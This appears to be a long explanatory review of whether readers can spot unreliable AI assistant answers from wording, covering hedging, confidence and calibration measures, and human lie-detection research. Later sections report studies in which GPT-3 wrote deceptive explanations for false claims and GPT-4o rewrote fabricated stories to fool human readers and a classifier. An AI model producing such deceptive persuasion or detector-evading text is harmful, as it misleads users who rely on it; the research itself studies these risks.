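# Can users tell from an AI assistant's wording when it is unreliable?

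## What it takes for wording to reveal an unreliable answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary prose. Each uses a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, computing at every step how likely each possible next piece is. Many of their answers are right and some are wrong. People tend to ask about things they do not know, so they often have little to judge an answer by except how it reads.

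Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capitals of Mauritania and Tanzania, and it replies "I'm confident the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" and "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." The first answer is right, but the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models express certainty, uses the second sentence as its example of a confident error. A reader who doesn't know the capitals can't tell from the wording which reply is wrong.

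One pair proves little, though. Assistants do sometimes write "I'm not sure" or "possibly", and a lay reader could learn a lot from these phrases if they appeared mostly in wrong answers. The question is whether, across many answers, such a reader can tell from the wording which ones are likely to be wrong.

### Three links

An assistant's wording can help users deal with unreliable answers only if three conditions hold. Wrong answers must differ in wording from right ones, at least on average. Readers must notice the difference and understand it. They must then act on it, by checking or dropping the doubtful answers while still accepting the sound ones.

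Psychologists call the first two cue validity and cue use. In Egon Brunswik's 1952 lens model, people judge something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient has cancer, from cues that accompany it only some of the time, such as symptoms. Cue validity is how closely a cue goes with the hidden fact, and cue use is how far the cue moves the judgment. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) expresses both as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no connection. For example, lies contain somewhat less detail than truthful statements (a correlation of −0.20 between lying and detail), and judges tend to take sparse statements for lies (−0.37). Detail therefore has modest validity as a cue, and judges read it in the right direction.

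To measure whether people use a cue, it is better to vary the cue and see whether their judgments change than to ask them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research on judgment and reports that people have real but partial insight into how they weigh cues, so their own accounts are not a safe measure.

With an AI assistant, the hidden fact is whether the answer is right, and "I'm not sure" is one possible cue. If that phrase appears equally often on right and wrong answers, it has no validity, and careful reading won't help. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found no hedge on 75.3% of wrong answers from five current models. Readers may also rely on cues unrelated to doubt, such as length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's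 trust without making them better at telling right answers from wrong.

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply the lens model to AI systems and add that a cue must be available to the user as well as relevant. A model may compute a figure that predicts its errors very well, but the user cannot use it unless the interface shows it.

They also distinguish a person's view of a system from what the person then does, which is the third link. Someone may think well of an assistant and still do the job alone because a mistake would have serious consequences, while someone with doubts may accept the answer because time is short. Doubt is useful only to a person who has another way to find the answer. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of multiple-choice explanations to the model's confidence, readers got better at recognising doubtful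 answers, but their final answers were no more accurate. A reader who learns that answer C is doubtful still doesn't know whether to pick A, B or D.

### Lies, errors and admitted uncertainty

A wary reader might be looking for a lie, an honest error or an admission of doubt, and each has different signs.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. As a working measure of a model's belief, it uses the answer the model gives when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

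An honest error is a false statement made without that knowledge. "Hallucinations", the usual name for plausible falsehoods from a language model, are often "honest mistakes", as *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were specific, confident and wrong, and there is no sign that any of the assistants was withholding the right one.

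Admitted uncertainty is part of how a speaker presents a statement and doesn't determine whether the statement is true. For example, "Possibly Nouakchott" is a hedged but correct answer when a user asks for the capital of Mauritania. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes a related distinction between an honest system, which states only what it believes, and a truthful one, which states only what is true. An assistant that plainly states a mistaken belief is honest but not truthful.

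People's habits for spotting false statements are mostly meant for detecting lies, and even at that they are right only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. There is still less reason to expect them to work on honest errors, because a speaker with nothing to hide shows no signs of concealment. Readers can reasonably hope instead that the assistant will express doubt where it is more likely to be wrong.

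### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

A *hedge* marks an answer as uncertain, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". A *strengthener* marks it as certain, as in "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". A *plain statement*, such as "It's Nouakchott", has neither. The examples come from Zhou and colleagues, who call hedges "weakeners". A plain statement is grammatically neutral, but readers may well hear it as certain, and whether wording can reveal an unreliable answer depends heavily on whether they do.

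The boundaries between these categories are unclear. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) separates words that make the content less precise, such as "about" and "somewhat", from phrases that lower the speaker's commitment, such as "I think". "The bridge is about 300 metres long" is a vaguer claim, while "I think the bridge is 300 metres long" makes the exact claim with less commitment. Phrases that name a source, such as "according to Wikipedia", can strengthen or weaken a claim. Researchers also divide the categories differently. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in the same middle category as plain statements, so some of the wrong answers they count as unhedged sounded mildly cautious.

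People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express uncertainty, gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". The speaker may be quite sure that the listener misunderstood and hedge only to be polite, which people do more with a boss or a teacher. Language models learn from human writing, so they presumably pick up polite hedges too. Polite hedges on correct answers make hedging a less reliable sign of error.

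### How a model can have confidence that its text does not show

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and selects a token. The user sees the selected tokens but not the probabilities. If a model gives answer C a probability of 0.46 and each alternative less, it may write "The answer is C", the same words it may use at 0.99. Steyvers and colleagues give an invented example in which the model's probability for C is 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

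"Model confidence" is a general term for the model's own estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers measure it in three main ways, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods into these three groups.

**Token probabilities.** For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. For a longer answer, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) therefore uses the geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is its square root, 0.6. The result depends heavily on the text before the answer, so a model has no single token confidence in an answer. Kim and Kang scored the same answers twice across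 five open models and four sets of questions. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

In **repeated sampling**, researchers ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each reply looks like a fact on its own, but the disagreement between them suggests guessing. The method misses errors that a model repeats, however. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

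The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. In a variant that Steyvers and colleagues used for short answers, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". Stated probabilities can be quite good in larger or newer models, but they can also be nearly worthless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Users who ask an ordinary question will not see these figures, because the model gives them only when specifically asked.

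The three estimates can disagree, so a finding that a model "was uncertain" but did not hedge depends partly on which estimate the researcher chose.

### Measuring whether confidence separates right from wrong

The same measures apply to a model's confidence and to a reader's. Suppose a reader rates five answers from 0 to 100 on how likely each is to be right. The reader gives the three right answers 90, 80 and 60, and the two wrong ones 85 and 50.

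Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, pair each right answer with each wrong one, which makes six pairs, and count how often the right answer has the higher rating:

- The right answer rated 90 beats both wrong ones.
- The one rated 80 beats 50 and loses to 85.
- The one rated 60 also beats 50 and loses to 85.

Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. This score, called the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

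AUC depends only on how the ratings rank the answers. If the reader takes 40 points off every rating, the AUC is still 0.67. This makes it a good test of whether the ratings carry real information. In the experiment by Kim and Kang, the AUC of the token scores rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, so the change of context reordered the answers rather than just raising all the scores. AUC also allows comparisons between ways of estimating confidence. On one set of mathematics questions, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives 0.79 for a single stated confidence and 0.66 for agreement between two samples, though this is a harsh test of sampling because two samples can only agree or disagree. The hedging that Sadi and colleagues coded had an AUC of 0.56.

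Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% confidence are right. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its band.

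For example, a reader gives 60 out of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 45 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 15 points. The reader gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 20 of those (50%) are right, a gap of 10 points. ECE is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. ECE is calculated from the size of the gaps, not their direction, so the same score can result from too much confidence or too little.

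Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. In this example, 65 of the 100 answers are right. A reader who knew only that and rated every answer at 65% would have an ECE of zero, because the rating matches the assistant's overall accuracy. Their AUC would be only 0.5, because identical ratings don't show which answers to check.

### Less trust without better judgment

The same problem arises when an assistant starts to hedge. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. A reader assumes that a plain statement has a 90% chance of being right and accepts it, but gives a hedged answer a 50% chance and looks it up. The table shows the results of four ways of adding "I'm not sure, but" to the answers.

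| Hedges on | Average trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers looked up | Share wrong among accepted | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 90% | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All 100 answers | 50% | 0 | 70 | none accepted | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50 answers at random (35 right, 15 wrong) | 70% | 15 | 35 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50 answers, including most wrong ones (25 right, 25 wrong) | 70% | 5 | 25 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.00 |

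Random hedging halves the number of wrong answers the reader accepts, from 30 to 15, but only because the reader accepts half as many answers, both right and wrong. An accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as before, and the reader has looked up 35 correct answers unnecessarily. The reader's average trust has fallen to 70%, exactly the assistant's accuracy, but the reader still cannot tell which answers are wrong.

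Moving the hedges so that most of the wrong answers carry them cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from three in ten to one in ten. The number of hedges and the average trust stay the same.

A researcher who reports only that hedging made people trust an assistant less, or accept fewer of its mistakes, has not shown that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because random hedges would have the same effects. The researcher also needs to report whether hedging made people accept fewer of the right answers.

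## How well people spot lies

Research on lying faces the same difficulty, because a judge who calls every statement a lie will catch all the lies. Psychologists therefore give people a mixture of lies and truths and count the mistakes on both. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others.

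In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 statements, each from a different speaker and a little under a minute long. Usually, half of the statements were lies. The judges did not know the speakers, had no polygraph or training, and had to decide on the spot without checking the statements.

Judges in these experiments were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. They called about 56% of statements true, which is a fairly mild truth bias, or tendency to believe statements.

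Accuracy in most studies was close to the average. The best group of judges reached 73% and the worst 31%, but the most extreme results came from studies with few judgments, where luck matters most. Bond and DePaulo estimate that, after allowing for sampling error, accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Judges' suspicion varied much more than their accuracy. Where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths). The extra doubt did not improve their judgment, which is also true of doubt raised by hedges placed at random.

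### Voice, face and text

Judges who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Those who had only the sound were right 53.0% of the time, and those who had both were right 54.0% of the time. Bond and DePaulo also found ten experimental comparisons between silent video and written transcripts, in which readers were more accurate than viewers. The readers' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who could hear the speaker. People therefore seem to lose little accuracy in spotting lies when they can't see or hear the speaker, although a modest loss could easily go undetected in so few comparisons.

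Those transcripts recorded speech, but von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues studied written lies in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024). They asked participants to describe a real plan for the weekend and then invent one, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the invented plan. Another 510 people, who knew that half of the statements were lies, each read one statement and earned £0.50 if they judged it correctly.

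The readers were right 46.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They made only 98 accusations of lying, 58 of which were wrong, and caught 40 of the 255 lies. But the texts did contain clues, since a language model classified 67% of statements correctly. The researchers trained it on four fifths of their collection and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out.

Professional experience makes little difference to how well people spot lies. Bond and DePaulo defined experts as people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 comparisons where experts and other people judged the same statements, the experts had no advantage. Across the literature, experts were somewhat more suspicious, judging 52% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for other judges.

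### What an accusation is worth

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. When most statements are true, a judge with the same habits does much worse at picking out the false ones.

If 10 of 100 statements are lies, a judge who catches 47% of lies flags about 5 of them. If the judge also wrongly disbelieves 39% of truths, that adds 35 of the other 90 statements. Only 12% of the roughly 40 flagged statements are then lies, compared with about 9% of the 60 accepted ones, so a flagged statement is only slightly more likely to be a lie. The judge is right about 60 times in 100, while somebody who believed everything would be right 90 times.

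The same two rates give a rough AUC. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a judge's skill at spotting lies from their general suspicion. The theory assumes that every statement seems dishonest to some degree, and that the judge calls it a lie if that degree passes a threshold. In its simplest form, the theory also assumes that apparent dishonesty follows bell curves of equal width for truths and lies, with a slightly higher average for lies.

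- If 39% of truths pass the threshold, it lies 0.28 standard deviations above the average truth.
- If 47% of lies pass it, it lies 0.08 standard deviations above the average lie.
- The two averages are therefore 0.20 standard deviations apart. This distance is the judge's d′ ("d prime").

The AUC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′ divided by the square root of 2. Here that point is 0.14, so the AUC is about 0.56, little better than the 0.5 of guessing. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group of judges and got an average of 0.24, equivalent to an AUC of 0.57.

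Their paper also gives a "d" of about 0.40, which is easily mistaken for the same measure. This d measures judges' success relative to how much judges differ from each other. Because judges differ little, even a small ability gives a fairly large d, and converting it in the same way would overstate how well people separate lies from truths.

### Bad habits or weak clues

People might fail to spot lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few clues. Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations against each other.

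The evidence that people look for the wrong signs of lying comes largely from what they say they do. A survey in 58 countries found that in 51 of them the most common belief about liars was that they avoid looking at you, but gaze has almost no connection with lying. Hartwig and Bond measured which speakers people actually disbelieved, and found that gaze mattered less than several other impressions. The table gives some of their correlations. A minus sign means that people who showed more of the feature were less likely to seem deceptive, or to be lying.

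| Impression or behaviour | Correlation with seeming deceptive | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Gives a plausible account | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Averts gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |

An impression of incompetence correlated most strongly with being judged deceptive (r = 0.59). Judges generally interpreted cues in the right direction but gave them far too much weight. Across 57 cues, the average strength of the correlation was 0.25 with judgments of deception and 0.09 with actual lying. Cues more strongly linked to lying were generally more strongly linked to judgments too, and Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges interpreted in the wrong direction.

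Competence may be an exception to this favorable picture. Only three studies, with 90 speakers in total, measured whether liars really seem less competent, so the estimate of −0.02 is uncertain. If it is roughly right, the impression that influences judges most does not help them spot lies.

To weigh the two explanations, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model equation, which splits accuracy into three factors:

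accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy here is the correlation between being judged a liar and being one. The predictability of lying is how well a statistical formula predicts who is lying from several cues. The predictability of judgments is how well a similar formula predicts whom the judges will disbelieve from the same cues. The match is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues.

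If the match were a perfect 1, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also applied the cues with perfect consistency, they would reach 0.36, the most these cues allow. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, cues predicted the facts at 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, judges would reach 0.47 without changing how they judge.

The 0.93 deserves some caution because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two factors. That is valid only if whatever the cues miss about lying is unrelated to whatever they miss about judgments. When they used estimates of that relationship from other fields, the match came out between 0.73 and 0.86. At those values, relying on the wrong cues could explain more of people's errors, but weak cues are still the larger problem.

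The result from von Schenk and colleagues fits less well, since their program found clues in the text that readers missed. But the program learned from over a thousand labelled examples, and few people ever get that kind of feedback on whether someone they believed was lying.

### Believing by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that the 54% average is misleading. His truth-default theory holds that people assume others are telling the truth unless something, such as a contradiction, makes them suspicious. If so, people should be good at recognizing truths and bad at recognizing lies, and their overall accuracy should depend on the proportion of each they judge.

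In 2001, Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed a formula in which overall accuracy is the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. With Bond and DePaulo's rates, a judge would be right 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true and 48% if nine in ten were lies. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of truths in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with that share, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data for truth bias and for the consequences of the usual even split between truths and lies.

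The objection is partly right. Believing people is sensible when most of them are honest, and an experiment in which half the statements are lies makes that policy look foolish. Judges would be more accurate in a mostly honest world because there would be more truths to believe, but they would be no better at telling a lie from a truth, and the AUC would still be 0.56.

Researchers also disagree about the theory. *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison* (2015) defends interpersonal deception theory, in which speaker and listener keep adjusting to each other, and argues that the base-rate experiments did not test it fairly. Street proposes instead that people have no fixed default and, when clues are weak, make an informed guess from what they know about the situation.

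Readers in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues knew that half of the statements were lies, but they accused only 19% of the writers. That looks more like believing people by default than making an informed guess. But an accusation could cost the writer a bonus, so some readers may have suspected a lie and chosen not to accuse the writer out of kindness.

### Laboratory lies

Critics often complain that laboratory lies are trivial and that a liar with something to lose would give more away. The evidence for this is mixed. In experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were motivated (a standardised difference of 0.17). Bond and DePaulo found no such benefit when they compared across all the studies, where judges were right 53.4% of the time with unmotivated speakers and 53.9% with motivated ones. Motivation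 did make speakers look less honest, whether or not they were lying.

A more serious limitation is that the judges cannot investigate. People who describe how they discovered a lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. According to research that Bond and DePaulo cite, they usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. Levine recommends comparing what a person says with what one can find out (Anderson, 2015, *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection*).

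Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment that shows how much people's ability to spot lies can vary. Every suspect had touched a briefcase, and the guilty ones had also stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers first revealed that they had found the suspect's fingerprints, guilty and innocent suspects alike gave a reasonable explanation, and judges could not tell them apart. When interviewers instead asked whether the suspect had touched the briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, many of the guilty denied it and so contradicted the evidence.

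Knowledge of the subject seems to help with written material too. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles on how people judge the news, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true stories as clearly more accurate than false ones, with a standardised difference of 1.12. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so here they leaned towards doubt. News readers can check a story against what they already know, and some false stories are presumably far-fetched. Readers in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues had neither advantage when judging a stranger's weekend plans.

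### Training, and the rule of detail

If judges already use cues roughly correctly, teaching them better cues should achieve little. Hartwig and Bond report that training studies have mostly found little or no gain. In one study, people improved slightly even after training in cues unrelated to lying, perhaps because any training makes people try harder.

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, told judges to ignore everything about a statement except how detailed it was. Detail is probably the best-supported verbal cue to deception. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, give a plausible reason. A person who lived through an event has a rich memory to draw on, while a liar has to invent details, each of which someone else might disprove.

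In two of the nine studies, 338 people read students' accounts of what they had just done on campus. Half of the accounts were false and came from students who had staged the theft of an exam paper. Readers who judged truthfulness in their own way, on a scale from −100 to 100, gave the true accounts an average of 27 and the false ones 25. Readers who rated only the amount of detail gave the true accounts an average of 37 and the false ones 15. Detail ratings had an AUC of 0.72 in one study and 0.71 in the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.53 for unguided judgment. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.56 for individual judges, because the researchers averaged many people's ratings of each statement, which cancels out much of the individual error.

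The researchers then tried the rule in live interviews. Four interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They correctly judged 79% of their 44 interviewees (91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars). In another study, people who judged only how much speakers averted their gaze could hardly tell lies from truths, so focusing on a single cue does not by itself explain the benefit.

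Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison between judges who used detail alone and judges who used detail plus three other cues. With a fixed cut-off like the one in the interviews, judges who used detail alone were right 67% of the time, almost the same as in the original study. The four-cue judges were right 64% of the time, compared with 59% in the original, so the advantage of using detail alone shrank from seven points to three. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, although their data were only 1.23 times as likely if the advantage is real as if it isn't. Without the fixed cut-off, judges who used detail alone did slightly worse than the four-cue judges.

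That replication had no group of unguided judges, so it could not show whether the rule beats intuition. Lob and colleagues, including Verschuere, tested this in three further experiments, and judges who used the rule did better than unguided judges in all three. The rule worked about as well with video as with text. It worked less well when truth-tellers deliberately looked away and liars held the viewer's gaze, so judges had not managed to ignore all other cues.

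The results from using the rule are the best evidence that ordinary people can do clearly better than 54%. They also qualify the conclusion that clues to lying hardly exist, since they show that one clue can be fairly strong in narrow circumstances. The liars had been told to lie about their own recent actions, and the truth-tellers were able and willing to go into detail. Verschuere and colleagues point out that liars with more at stake might add details to make their stories more credible.

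### Hearing that someone is unsure

Liars try to hide what they know, but people who are merely unsure of an answer usually have no reason to hide their doubt, and listeners notice much of it.

Smith and Clark (1993), in *On the Course of Answering Questions*, asked people general-knowledge questions and had them report how strongly they felt they knew each answer, a feeling psychologists call the feeling of knowing. When this feeling was weak, people took longer to answer, said "um" and "uh" more, hedged more and often let their voice rise at the end, as if asking a question.

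Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, played listeners recordings of people replying to questions and asked them to judge what the speaker knew. Listeners had less faith in an answer that came after a long pause or with a rising tone. When the speaker gave no answer, a long pause made listeners think it more likely that the speaker did know. A slow "I don't know" suggests that the speaker was searching for something half-remembered.

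Seeing a speaker's face can help people judge how certain the speaker is, although it helps little in detecting lies. In *Audiovisual Prosody and Feeling of Knowing*, Swerts and Krahmer (2005) showed people recordings of speakers answering questions. Viewers judged the speakers' certainty best when they had both picture and sound.

Listeners in these experiments detect how sure the speaker feels. A speaker who is sure but wrong still sounds sure, so even reading someone's certainty perfectly is useful only to the extent that the certainty is accurate.

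A listener who suspects a lie may hear guilt in the same hesitation that sounds like doubt to a listener wondering whether the speaker knows the answer. In Hartwig and Bond's data, sounding uncertain correlated much more strongly with seeming deceptive (0.43) than with actually lying (0.14).

### From speakers to AI text

Truth bias probably applies to AI text in some form. Bond and DePaulo found that people believe a speaker more when they are part of the conversation than when they watch it from outside, and a user is part of the conversation with an assistant. Readers in von Schenk and colleagues' study made few accusations of lying, which suggests that writing alone does not make readers suspicious. The base-rate calculation also applies. When most of an assistant's answers are right and a reader is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, most of the answers the reader starts to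 distrust will be correct.

The loss of voice and face matters more for reading uncertainty than for catching lies. Written answers lack nearly all the cues that Brennan and Williams's listeners relied on, such as a rising tone or an "um" (unless the model writes one as a word), so readers have only hedging phrases to judge by. Assistants also generally write fluent, well-organised prose, which readers may take for competence, and seeming competent is what most protects a human speaker from suspicion.

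Other findings do not apply to AI assistants, because most AI errors are not lies, although text in which an assistant argues for something false is closer to the situation in these experiments. The rule of detail applies least, because it depends on truthful people remembering details that liars have to invent at some risk. A language model can write specific details whether or not they are true. For example, ChatGPT invented an expansion of PGGB that a reader who took detail as a sign of truth would have believed.

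## When AI text argues for something false

A language model will often argue for a false claim if asked, so researchers can test how readers respond to these arguments. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, with 1,192 people who each judged 20 statements.

The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for news headlines and trivia. Each statement got one honest explanation and one deceptive one, which argued that a true statement was false or a false one true. One false statement was that the black box in a plane is black. The honest explanation mentioned the bright orange paint, while the deceptive one described a corrosion-proof paint "commonly known as matte black". The two kinds of explanation did not differ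 significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers could not use these features to tell them apart.

About half the participants judged headlines and the rest judged trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict and others also saw an explanation. About half the verdicts were deceptive, but participants learned this only at the end.

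The table gives average ratings of the headlines after people had seen the verdict, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| What readers saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After honest explanations, readers rated true headlines about two points above false ones. After deceptive explanations, they rated true headlines slightly below false ones. Most of this difference came from the AI's verdict on whether the headline was true. Compared with an honest verdict, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation increased each effect by another 0.25 points.

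Trivia is probably closer than political news to what people ask an assistant, and with trivia, explanations made no detectable difference. A deceptive verdict without an explanation still raised ratings of false statements to 3.48 and lowered ratings of true ones to 2.43. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because they have less at stake.

Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.68 points against 0.39 for false headlines and 0.94 against 0.54 for true ones. This does not show that the deceptive arguments were more convincing, as the paper's title claims, because readers were already partly right before they saw the AI's verdict, so deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. If nearly everyone moved towards the AI's view, readers started at about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones.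 An honest explanation could then lower the rating of a false headline by at most one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to three.

### Bad logic, knowledge and careful thinking

An explanation is logically valid if the verdict follows from it, whether or not the explanation is true. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was invalid because it described a bus tour with a different name, which would not make the headline true even if the tour existed. In the final version of *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), which covers only the headlines, invalid deceptive explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

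Readers therefore seem to notice some bad reasoning, but a correct verdict can come with an invalid explanation. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the honest explanation was only that Biden had been in Poland in March, with no mention of troops. The researchers deliberately included valid and invalid explanations for both correct and wrong verdicts, so their experiment cannot show how often bad logic accompanies wrong answers in ordinary use.

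People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not significantly better at resisting deceptive verdicts on headlines, whether or not the verdicts came with explanations. The test uses reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers to measure how readily people question their first thought.

When an AI gave deceptive explanations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were not more likely to believe false headlines, though their knowledge no longer helped much. Danry and colleagues suggest that such people may be more likely to believe them, based on a coefficient of 0.18. But that coefficient measures how the effect of knowledge changes when the AI adds an explanation, and it must be combined with the model's other coefficients to find the effect itself. When people saw only a deceptive verdict, each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge went with a rating 0.16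 points lower for false headlines. When they also saw an explanation, the difference was 0.05 points.

That study did not test whether false arguments from people would work as well as a model's. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares human and AI advisers who argued for true or false answers. True claims had the clearest advantage over false ones when the adviser was human. A helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. False claims may therefore be especially persuasive when they come from an assistant that is usually right.

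### Rewriting a story to pass the reader's test

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used text written to exploit the rule of judging statements only by their detail. GPT-3's explanations were not written to exploit any particular reading habit.

The study used 243 true stories that people had written about recent events in their lives, and 262 fabricated ones by people who had read a short summary of such an event and imagined the rest. Readers who rated truthfulness directly could not tell them apart, giving the true stories an average of 6.00 out of 10 and the fabricated ones 6.13, a standardised difference (d) of −0.07. Readers who rated only detail did somewhat better, giving the true stories an average of 6.73 and the fabricated ones 6.23 (d = 0.30). Judging by detail alone had worked much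 better in one of the original studies (d = 0.97).

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to rewrite the fabricated stories, telling it that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. A new group of readers applied the rule and gave the true stories 6.87 and the rewritten ones 6.93 (d = −0.04). The rewritten stories were shorter, averaging 242 words against 360 for the true ones. The paper's abstract also presents the −0.07 as a result of rewriting, but its tables show that it comes from the original stories.

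For comparison, GPT-4o rewrote the same stories to fool a simple program that classified them by the words they contained. The table shows how well the program and readers using the rule could then tell true stories from fabricated ones.

| Fabricated stories | Readers rating detail (AUC) | Program (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 64% |
| Rewritten to fool readers | 0.50 | 63% |
| Rewritten to fool the program | 0.61 | 51% |

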